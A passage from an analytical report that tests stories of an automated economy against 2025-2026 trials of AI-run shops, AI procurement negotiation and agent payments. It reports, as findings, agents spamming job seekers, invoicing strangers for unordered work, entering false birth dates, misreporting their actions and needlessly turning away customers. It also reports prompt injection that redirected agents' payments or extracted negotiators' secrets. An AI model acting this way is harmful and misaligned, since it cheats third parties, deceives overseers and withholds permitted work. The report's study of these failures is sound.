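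By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the local news site SFGate, who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model. If the shop kept losing $8,000 a month, the money would run out around April 2027, about two years before the lease ends.

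A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December, shows that Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. The same screen displays an unexplained figure of $26,247.21. If that is total sales since April, the shop takes in about $3,400 a month, less than two full-time clerks would earn at California's minimum wage. If it is the remaining cash, the shop has spent almost three quarters of its capital.

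Luna also has less authority than its publicity suggests. In June, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. Two months later the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and news outlets ran headlines saying that an AI had fired a human. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months before and lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

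The Stockholm café also belongs to Andon Labs, and an agent called Mona manages it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was enthusiastic about its first two weeks, but Mona made some poor purchases. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

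Two busy weeks don't show that a café can last, especially one with a famous manager. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's voice, acknowledges that some of the San Francisco shop's early customers came out of curiosity about the AI.

### Seven models with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs began with a single agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave it 24 hours to expand a working iPhone app with 61 users (*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*). The agent gained five users and no new revenue. Its cash fell from $350 to $250.50, but the company put the total loss at $447, presumably because it included the cost of running the model.

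A larger trial followed in August 2026. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how seven models each got a computer, an email address and a bank account with $300, and had 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they attracted 11 real visitors and no customers. The only income was $5 that Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, had paid itself.

Most of the agents spent most of their time asleep, meaning they had told the program not to call them for a while. One slept for more than 40 hours straight. The busiest ones did more harm. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from a web forum and sent them repeated advertisements for a résumé service. Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, emailed programmers free reviews of their code until the email services blocked it. It then turned to the payment company Stripe, which would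 email the invoices for it, and billed 50 strangers a total of $12,350 for more detailed reviews they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled the invoices.

The seven agents spent about $360 from their accounts, but running them cost about $2,800, or $400 each. A firm that replaces its managers with agents still has to pay to run the agents.

### Make Me a Million-Bench

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is the most useful of these trials because it gave several of the strongest public models the same rules and money. Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each devised and ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each one. Faisal (2026) describes the conditions in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser, and its agent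 could create sub-agents. Agents couldn't contact strangers to make sales. They had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds readily and offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours, and Andon Labs published the results on 5 December.

All fifteen businesses lost money. The table gives each model's total for its five businesses. The sales and losses come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and the revenue comes from Faisal. Spending is revenue plus losses.

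| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 |

The largest single loss was at Fable's Same Day Funeral Programs, which made printed programs for funerals. It sold two orders for $338, or $169 each, and lost $503. It must therefore have spent

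$338 + $503 = $841,

most of its $1,000. Heavy advertising was the main reason for Fable's losses. Even if extra orders had cost nothing to fill, the business would have needed five to break even (5 × $169 = $845).

Fable's businesses turned 1.7 percent of clicks on their advertisements into sales, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, with the same clicks and spending, the funeral business would have taken in about $795 and still lost about $46. Fable's Rescheck Desk, which sold builders the energy reports they need for permits, spent $450 and made four sales for $316, a loss of $134. At 4 percent, it would have taken in about $743 and made a profit of $293, and Fable's five businesses together would have lost only about $69. So Andon Labs has some reason to conclude that the models are getting close to running a profitable business, although none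 of these figures includes the cost of running the model.

Astra had the smallest loss because it spent the least. Fable got back about 41 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent, and Neon got back 9 cents. Because spending lost money, a model that left all $5,000 in the bank would have beaten all three. Andon Labs said Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

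Astra's inactivity was only partly strategic. It wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it asked for human help 21 times in a trial that allowed none. It also turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. It spent $65 per business on advertising. At Fable's cost per click, that would have bought about 120 clicks across all five businesses, enough for two sales at Fable's rate of sales per click, so Astra's lack of sales could easily be bad luck.

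### Memory, judgment, customers and honesty

Luna's lost attendance policy is a typical memory failure, since Luna had the policy in its records but didn't look for it. Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, had similar trouble in a test with about 25 Fortune journalists. When they sent it dozens of requests at once, it recorded items as bought that it hadn't bought, then ordered everything the night before the event. Better records helped Claudius, which rarely sold at a loss once it could see what each item had cost. It is less clear that newer models have better memories, because Luna ran on a more recent model than Claudius did.

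The agents' judgment has improved most in resisting tricks. In late 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI-run vending machine to give away its entire stock. A few months later, Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff. The comparison is rough because the testers and the setup were different. The agents' practical sense is still uneven, as Mona's eggs and Astra's reading of the delivery rule show.

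Finding customers is the agents' greatest weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of $9,619 in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of a year in the vending business, but earned nothing in either of Bottleneck Labs' trials. GPT-6 Astra did best in the simulation among the models listed, with $15,515, but its successor sold nothing in December. The simulation supplies buyers, and an office vending machine has people walking past it all day, but a new website has to attract its own customers.

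In Version 1d of Critch's story, the automated organizations get rich by making deals over email. Bottleneck Labs' agents sent 2,797 emails, which mostly produced complaints. Fable's eleven sales are an improvement on none, but it had more than three times as much money per business. The ban on contacting strangers may also have pushed it toward advertising, which brought in all twelve sales in the trial.

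Honesty seems to depend more on the model than on its age. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have. Fable, under the same rules, refused to enter a false date because that would be "a false statement about identity". OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an incident database written by software, reports that Luna, which ran on an older Claude model, made false claims about what it had done in the shop.

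Some of these problems arise because sign-up forms require a person who has a birth date and can agree to a contract. Neon invented such a person, while Astra and Fable got stuck. Faster progress on honesty could therefore make the agents more dependent on people until websites change their forms.

### What trials by AI evaluators can show

Most businesses that people start would probably lose money in their first 77 hours too, because they have to pay for advertising first and take months to find regular customers. *Make Me a Million-Bench* did not compare the models with human founders who had $1,000 and the same rules. The closest comparison is the 4 percent conversion rate, but it comes from businesses that have had time to improve their advertisements. Five businesses per model is also a small sample, and the holiday season affected demand.

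The evaluators also have purposes besides profit. A clerk at Andon Market told Axios, "We're not pushing sales." According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Andon Labs doesn't consider the shop a commercial venture and wants to document how agents fail when they have real money and authority. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. Those aims make the shop a poor guide to profits. An owner who needed the money would have overruled Luna about the candles by now, and a less famous shop would have attracted fewer visitors.

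An established firm would also be easier for an agent to take over, because it already has customers, suppliers and a reputation. Bottleneck Labs' first trial came closest to testing this, but the business was an app with only 61 users. Petersson recommends that large companies let an AI run a copy of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. That would be a much better test if the companies published the results.

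Petersson, who sells the technology, estimated in June that AI was two years from being able to run a company like Walmart. He also said that agents perform better in simpler businesses, and the vending machine remains his best example. The trials do show which failures to expect when an agent has real money. Several of these, including invoices for unordered goods, would be hard to discover in a simulation.

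### Who signs for a company without people

Andon Market's website describes it as San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and has a motto signed "Luna, Owner". But Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. If the shop stopped paying its rent or wages, the landlord and the clerks would have to pursue Andon Labs, since company law doesn't let an AI model own a shop. SFGate's reporter found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist.

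The same goes for the café. Petersson was proud that it had passed an inspection by Sweden's strict labor authorities. Passing suggests an agent can run a workplace that meets the rules, but it doesn't show that the authorities would accept an employer with no people behind it.

Ordinary businesses may soon be able to use AI this way. In September Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform, Pion, to other organizations as a research preview with a waiting list. It described Pion as an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously". The best public evidence of what Pion can do comes from *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which ran on the platform and in which fifteen businesses lost money.

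Petersson thinks the danger to existing companies will come from AI-first rivals with almost no people, which is close to what happens in Critch's stories. No company in these trials has taken noticeable business from a rival, and none has shown that it can operate commercially without people who approve its decisions or are responsible for its debts.

### Verdict on link 4

Link 4 has *appeared in part*, and only in experiments. The fifteen businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench* come closest, because agents chose what to sell, set the prices and bought advertising without a person approving each step. They operated at delegation level 3 for three days. None of the businesses hired anyone, however. Luna did make decisions about staff, but people at Andon Labs reviewed at least the most serious one.

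This is weak evidence for the rest of the story, since startups that test AI would run such experiments under ordinary automation too. It also doesn't yet support Critch's claim about competition. In his stories, companies hand decisions to software because doing so makes more money, but so far it has mostly lost money outside a few office vending machines. The verdict would change to *appeared* if ordinary companies ran for a year or more with no person approving prices, purchases or hiring, and their accounts showed that their own sales covered the cost of the agents.

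## Procurement and negotiation between machines

The AI-run businesses of 2025 and 2026 bought from ordinary suppliers and sold to people, so they couldn't show whether automated companies gain by dealing with each other. Link 5 (deals at machine speed) depends on such gains. In Critch's stories, automated companies respond faster, handle more deals and bargain better, so they come to prefer each other as partners.

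### Machine trading before AI agents

Since the 1970s, large retailers and carmakers have exchanged orders and invoices with their suppliers as files in a fixed format, a practice called electronic data interchange. People negotiate the terms, and the software only repeats them. On stock exchanges, high-frequency trading firms run programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, and by most estimates these firms account for about half of the trading in American shares.

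Online advertising runs almost as fast and is easier to follow. When someone opens a news page, the page sends an exchange a description of its empty ad space and of the reader. The exchange passes this on to many bidding programs, which have about a tenth of a second to reply. Suppose one of them works for a shoe shop that makes $40 on each sale. The program predicts that 0.5 percent of readers like this one will click on the ad and that 2 percent of those will buy, so showing the ad once is worth

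0.005 × 0.02 × $40 = $0.004.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays what the runner-up offered, so the program can safely bid the full 0.4 cents. If the runner-up bids 0.3 cents, the shop pays 0.3 cents, and its ad appears as the page loads. (Many exchanges now charge winners their own bid, so programs bid a little less than the space is worth to the advertiser.) Nobody at the shop or the newspaper approves the sale, which puts it at delegation level 4.

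Exchanges make billions of these sales a day, but at 0.3 cents each, a million of them come to only $3,000. The programs settle only the price, because the exchange has standardized everything else, and a bad bid wastes a fraction of a cent. The money comes from businesses that want human customers. These markets were thriving well before 2021, so their volume is about what we would expect from ordinary automation.

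High-frequency trading offers Critch some support. Trading firms paid for private cables and microwave links to save a few milliseconds, and software took over nearly all the trading once done by people shouting on exchange floors. Competition on speed can evidently push people out of a market when the goods are identical and the fastest offer wins, but most procurement doesn't meet those conditions.

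### How software bargains with a supplier

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that about a fifth had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation, because hiring more buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than it gained. Walmart turned instead to a chatbot made by Pactum, a company with Estonian founders.

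The work starts before any conversation. Analysts write down what each term is worth to the buyer, which the trade magazine Chain Store Age calls mapping the "value function". Suppose a retailer spends $100,000 a year on shopping cart repairs and borrows money at 6 percent. Paying the repair company 20 days sooner costs the retailer

$100,000 × 0.06 × 20 ÷ 365 ≈ $329 a year.

If the repair company borrows at 15 percent, the earlier payment is worth about $822 to it. The chatbot can therefore offer faster payment in return for a 0.5 percent discount, or $500. The retailer gains $171 and the repair company gains $322.

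The buyer's staff also set limits on what the chatbot may concede. At Walmart, these covered payment, contract termination and business growth, according to ASCM, an association of supply chain professionals. The chatbot then makes an offer in a text conversation, the supplier accepts or makes a counteroffer, and the chatbot tries other combinations within its limits. Human buyers handle the exceptions. After the two sides agree, Walmart's purchasing records update automatically.

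Walmart Canada tested a negotiating chatbot in a three-month pilot in 2021. The pilot involved five buyers and 89 suppliers of things Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain, an industry conference. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of the suppliers, against a target of 20 percent. *Understanding Walmart’s Automated Supplier Negotiations* puts the average saving at 1.5 percent, with payment terms extended to an average of 35 days. Walmart later took the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. ASCM reports that in those countries it reached deals with 68 percent of suppliers, saved an average of 3 percent and ran 2,000 negotiations at once.

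Pactum's co-founder told Fortune (2021) that Walmart gained 2.8 to 6.8 percent in profitability from each deal, a range that starts near the top of the figures in the other accounts. Much of the saving may also be money the supplier would otherwise have kept. Walmart benefits either way, but only a trade like the one over the cart repairs leaves both companies better off.

### When the supplier is a person

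The pilot's negotiations took an average of 11 days. The chatbot could answer at once, but a person at the supplier had to find time to read the offer and think about it. ASCM adds that suppliers liked being able to consider offers at their own pace. At this stage, software mainly lets a company hold many more negotiations, and each one can still be slow.

Many of the negotiations that software now handles would never have happened otherwise. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement startup Lio, said large companies used to ignore purchases below $50,000 because they had nobody free to negotiate them. Bao's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, an account of the interview with Keil, also describes how Lio's customers come to trust the software. At first a person confirms every round. Later, customers let it negotiate alone on purchases of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, but engineers stay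 involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions.

Companies have given the software different amounts of authority. According to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025), Walmart lets the software settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, which is level 3. At the shipping company Maersk, a person approves the final agreement, which is level 2. The software there got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier.

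None of this gives Walmart a reason to drop suppliers that rely on people. They are the ones it saves money on.

### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania seemed to go much further in public procurement. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the rank of minister to an AI system called Diella and promised that it would take over decisions on public tenders. Diella had started as a chatbot at the state's information technology agency, which used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). The rank gave Diella no legal authority of its own, since the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it.

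More than a year later, the use of AI in tenders was still only planned. In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said it would begin that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. According to an undated government statement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, she was aiming for autumn of the following year.

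Diella's visible work has been more like a spokesperson's. In November it presented a new centralized purchasing system in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella.

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that investigators are looking into alleged bid rigging at the agency that built Diella. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The allegations concern people, and they would matter even if the software worked perfectly, because whoever configures such a system can influence which bids win. There is no good evidence that Diella has awarded a contract, so it does not support link 5.

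### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco had AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted items, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on Slack, a workplace chat program, and no person could step in or approve a deal.

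Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to use Opus or Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees didn't learn which until they had answered a survey about all four.

In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with more than 500 items on offer. The employees then met and exchanged the goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which suggests that his agent matched his taste without accounting for what he needed.

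Opus, the stronger model, had a clear advantage over Haiku. In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which is about 13 and 12 percent of the mean price of $20.05. In one case Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

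The people with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice. They rated their deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

A 12 percent difference in purchase prices would wipe out the profits of many firms. But that difference is probably close to an upper limit, because a used bike has no market price, while a company buying steel can look one up. No people bargained in the experiment, so it can't show that a firm with an AI negotiator beats a firm with a human one. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive.

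The unnoticed losses complicate Critch's control loop, because a firm that can't tell its agent is losing has no reason to replace it. Competition could still affect that firm, though more slowly, by leaving it with less money than its rivals.

### Magentic Marketplace and later tests

Microsoft researchers built a less friendly market as a simulation. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, created up to 100 imaginary customers and 300 imaginary businesses, either restaurants or contractors, with an agent for each. A customer's agent searches for businesses, sends them messages, receives proposals and pays for one. The researchers scored each purchase as

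utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. They set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, its value is $20. An agent that buys the right meal for $9 scores 11, and one that buys it at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted scores −9.

When the researchers gave agents the three best matches, some models came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. They did worse with an ordinary search. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut total utility by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

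The agents also accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and they warn that businesses might then invest in speed and neglect quality.

Some businesses in the simulation cheated by inventing awards and reviews, spreading scare stories about competitors, or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the cheating business.

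The first-offer habit would produce something like link 5, but for a reason Critch didn't give. These agents chose quick partners because they didn't compare offers, not because delay was costly. A firm with such an agent would overpay, so competition should eventually correct the habit. Until then, suppliers would have a strong reason to automate their quotes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers better.

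Bargaining skill was still uneven at the end of 2026. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had AI buyers and sellers negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, warranty and delivery date. Sellers got worse deals when they were told what the buyers cared about most, and failed negotiations rose from 13 to 22 percent. The sellers gave away the preferred model, color and interior and got little in return.

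Agents do better when they have fewer terms to negotiate. In Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models bargained over only a quantity and a payment and agreed in 98.9 percent of 9,840 negotiations. An agreement can still be a bad deal for one side.

Firms would also have to keep their negotiating limits secret. In a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, one of the best performers used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their private positions, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Human buyers can give away secrets too, but a trick that works on one agent could work on all its copies at once.

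### Whether any two firms trade at level 4

The best candidates for trade between AI agents are on a platform run by Keelvar, which sells software for sourcing events, in which a buyer invites several suppliers to bid. Holland (2026), in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, reports that by July 2026 buyers' agents ran 90 percent of these events. Suppliers' agents began bidding in December 2025, when they took part in 74 events. In July 2026 they took part in 1,420, about 8 percent of the total. Most were for things like freight, parcels, packaging and maintenance supplies, whose prices follow a formula.

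Holland, who founded and runs Keelvar, describes almost exactly the mechanism in Critch's stories. A supplier's agent that quotes within minutes, even at 2 a.m. on a public holiday, wins orders that a person never sees. The average event took about 26 days in early 2023 and under two days in mid-2026, and half now finish within about two hours. Some of that fall must come from the thousands of small, simple purchases now included in the average.

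The 1,420 events weren't all deals between machines. Holland counts an event if even one supplier used an agent, so a person may have won it. The buyer's agent recommends a winner at the end. Holland advises companies to require human approval above a spending threshold, but the figures don't show how many awards a person approved. The suppliers' agents also apply pricing rules their suppliers wrote beforehand, so they resemble the bidders in an ad auction more than the hagglers in Project Deal.

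Even so, some pairs of firms very probably trade at level 4 here. If a small freight order falls below the buyer's threshold and an automated carrier makes the best bid, nobody at either company needs to approve the order.

Contracts that agents negotiate in ordinary language are much rarer. In 2026 two startups, ClawBank and Shodai, announced that AI agents had agreed on the scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms of a contract and signed it through a standard electronic signature service. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, attributes this account to the companies, which sell the tools for such contracts. It describes a single demonstration, very different from ordinary trade in steel or construction.

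Automated buyers show little sign yet of shutting out suppliers who rely on people. Suppliers' response rates have risen on Keelvar's platform. Events run by people have roughly tripled since 2023, to about 1,700 a month, and include the largest and most strategic negotiations. Most automated events are for purchases that companies previously made without asking for competing bids.

### Verdict on link 5

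Link 5 has *appeared in part*. In share trading and advertising, software on both sides settles terms faster than people could, and it has started to do so in freight and a few other kinds of routine purchasing. Buyers' software clearly handles more deals than their staff could. The evidence that it bargains better is weaker. Walmart saved 1.5 to 3 percent, and the price advantage in Project Deal came from using a stronger model than the other side.

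As with the earlier links, this is only weak evidence for the rest of the story. The evidence would be stronger if automated firms chose to trade with each other and other firms lost out. Holland predicts that agents will be on both sides of more than half of Keelvar's events by the end of 2027. The verdict would change to *appeared* if purchasing records from several ordinary industries then showed automated suppliers winning most of those orders without human approval, at the expense of suppliers who still quote by hand.

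## Payments made by AI agents

When two programs agree on a deal, one has to pay the other. In Critch's stories, the companies either switch to digital currencies (Version 1a) or use banks that have automated (Version 1c). Either method counts toward link 6 (money that moves without people), as long as no person approves each payment.

Some payments were automated long before AI agents. A direct debit pays the electricity bill every month without the customer approving each payment, and no bank employee looks at an ordinary card payment. The customer still chooses the electricity company, but newer services let software decide what to buy and then pay for it, as the agents in *Make Me a Million-Bench* did with their debit cards.

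### A payment in digital currency

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, launched a payment standard called x402 on 6 May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a decades-old web response code that websites hardly ever used.

*Introducing x402* (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025) describes the steps in a payment. Suppose an agent researching a company requests a financial report from a data seller. The seller's server replies with the code 402 and a price, say 2 cents. The agent signs an authorization to transfer 2 cents in USDC and repeats the request with the authorization attached. (USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer, Circle, promises to redeem for a dollar.) A third company, called a facilitator, checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. The server then sends the report.

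This is delegation level 3. The owner decides how much money to put in the agent's wallet, and the agent decides what to spend it on. It would be level 4 if the two programs negotiated the price, but an x402 seller usually sets it.

Nobody can reverse the transfer once it is on the blockchain, so an agent's careless payments are expensive. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that had x402 wallets. When a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents did so in 52 of 108 cases.

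### A payment by card

Mastercard introduced its Agent Pay program in April 2025, and Visa has a similar one. Suppose a shopper lets an agent spend up to $60 per order on groceries. The card network gives the agent a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within the shopper's limit. The agent fills a basket for $48 and gives the token to the shop, whose payment company passes it to the network. The network checks that the order is within the limit, which a $75 order would fail. It then replaces the token with the real card number and asks the shopper's bank for approval. The bank's software checks that the shopper has enough money, looks for signs of fraud and replies within seconds.

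This is also level 3, but a bank takes part in every payment, and the shopper can dispute a charge afterward. The payment company Stripe built ChatGPT a stricter token that works for only one merchant and one cart total. The shopper approves each purchase before Stripe issues the token, so this is level 2.

The two routes suit different amounts. A typical American card processor charges an online shop about 30 cents plus 2.9 percent. On a 26-cent sale the fee is about 31 cents, more than the sale. Blockchain fees are far lower. In Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, they work out at about a quarter of a cent per x402 payment, and the facilitator pays them. Visa expects cards to handle larger purchases and stablecoins to handle tiny ones, according to The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026). Visa earns its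 money from cards, but the difference in fees supports its forecast. Lower fees on small payments also give agents a different reason to use digital currency from the one in 1a, where the companies leave banks because banks are slow.

Several other standards compete with x402 or work alongside it. Google's AP2 is a way to prove that a user authorized an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, connects AI assistants to shops. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched MPP in March 2026 for payments between machines. In its first few weeks, MPP carried roughly 115,000 payments worth about $25,000 in total, according to Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up*. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that merchants will need several of these standards, because they do different jobs and probably none will replace the others.

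### How much of x402's money comes from agents

Anyone can read x402 payments on the blockchain, so researchers know more about them than about agents' card payments. The most useful measurement comes from TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, added up the payments that known facilitators had handled on three blockchains between May 2025 and early September 2026. The total was $52.7 million over 198.9 million payments, for an average of

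$52.7 million ÷ 198.9 million ≈ $0.26.

Hodge then removed three kinds of payment that probably weren't commerce: payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. That left $25.62 million, a little under half.

Most of this was probably still not from AI agents. A script that fetches the same data every hour can use x402 just as easily, and it leaves the same record. So Hodge used two tests, one easy to pass and one hard. The easy test counted a payer as a possible agent if its payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. To pass the hard test, the payer also had to keep this up for months, and it had to have either paid more than one seller or joined a public registry of agents. The hard test attributed 0.6 percent of the screened money to agents, and the easy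 one 7.5 percent:

$25.62 million × 0.006 ≈ $0.15 million

$25.62 million × 0.075 ≈ $1.9 million.

That works out to about $10,000 to $120,000 a month over sixteen months. Hodge also estimates that agents moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month during 2026, close to the lower figure.

Both tests could miss real agents. Hodge points out that many agents may have a single purpose and repeatedly pay one service the same price, which the tests would classify as the behavior of a script. An agent also fails if most of its purchases are for several dollars, or if its main seller has only nine customers. The hard test also excludes any agent that is only a few weeks old. But an ordinary script passes the easy test if the prices it pays happen to vary. The true figure could therefore lie outside the range, though it would have to be about thirteen times the upper estimate to exceed the $25.62 million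 that passed the screens.

In late 2025, the buyers paid mostly for speculation, much of it apparently in meme coins, which are tokens people trade largely as a joke or a gamble. One AI analysis service also received a burst of payments then. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went to a single payment contract, and AI services became prominent again in the middle of the year.

### Payments that go in circles

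Other researchers have tried to work out how much of x402's traffic is people paying themselves. This is hard because an x402 payment looks exactly like any other USDC transfer of the same technical type, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains.

Artemis, a company that analyzes blockchain data, looks for self-dealing, in which one wallet is both buyer and seller, and for wash trading, in which the seller's money flows back around. Vaughn, writing for the news site Forkast, reported its estimate that about half of x402 payments were artificial. Its other estimates vary widely:

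| Period | Share of payments that Artemis considered artificial |
|---|---|
| Early days of x402 | About 90 percent |
| December 2025 | About 48 percent (81 percent by value) |
| 9 November 2025 to 7 February 2026 | 64 percent on average, 90 percent on the worst day |
| Early 2026 | 20 to 30 percent |

The December figures come from CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site, and the average for the three months comes from Four Pillars, a research firm. In a second article, Four Pillars gives the first and last rows and interprets the fall as a sign of real economic activity. The figures for overlapping periods are hard to reconcile. Some of the difference may be real, since x402 traffic is erratic. BeInCrypto reported that it fell from about 731,000 payments a day in December to about 57,000 in February. But Artemis also keeps refining its method, and outsiders can't check the result because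 some of the details are kept secret to stop cheats from getting around the method.

Ling and colleagues, who published their method, studied 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million over 280 days ending in June 2026. The payments were made on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 traffic. They grouped wallets by tracing where each wallet's money had come from. In 21 percent of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed group. Another 64 percent stayed within a group of linked wallets. Those payments may be genuine, because a company that manages wallets for many customers can produce the same pattern, but they don't show that independent buyers are using x402. Only the remaining 15 percent left the payer's group or came from a wallet in no known group.

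The closed loops made up 54 percent of the value, so at most $20.3 million could be genuine trade. Only $187,861 can be shown to have gone to sellers listed in x402's main catalog. The catalog had 25,163 listings on Base but just 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

The methods give fairly similar estimates of how much money is left after screening. TRM Labs arrived at $25.6 million, Ling and colleagues at no more than $20.3 million on one blockchain, and Visa and Artemis first at $15 million and later at $19 million. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that roughly 4,000 wallets accounted for about 90 percent of the $19 million. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives a much lower count of $639,049 on Base, from 21 facilitators. None of these totals separates agents from scripts, which is why Hodge's two tests matter so much.

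### Instant Checkout and AI Pay

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy one item at a time from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), users would "explicitly confirm each step", so Instant Checkout was level 2.

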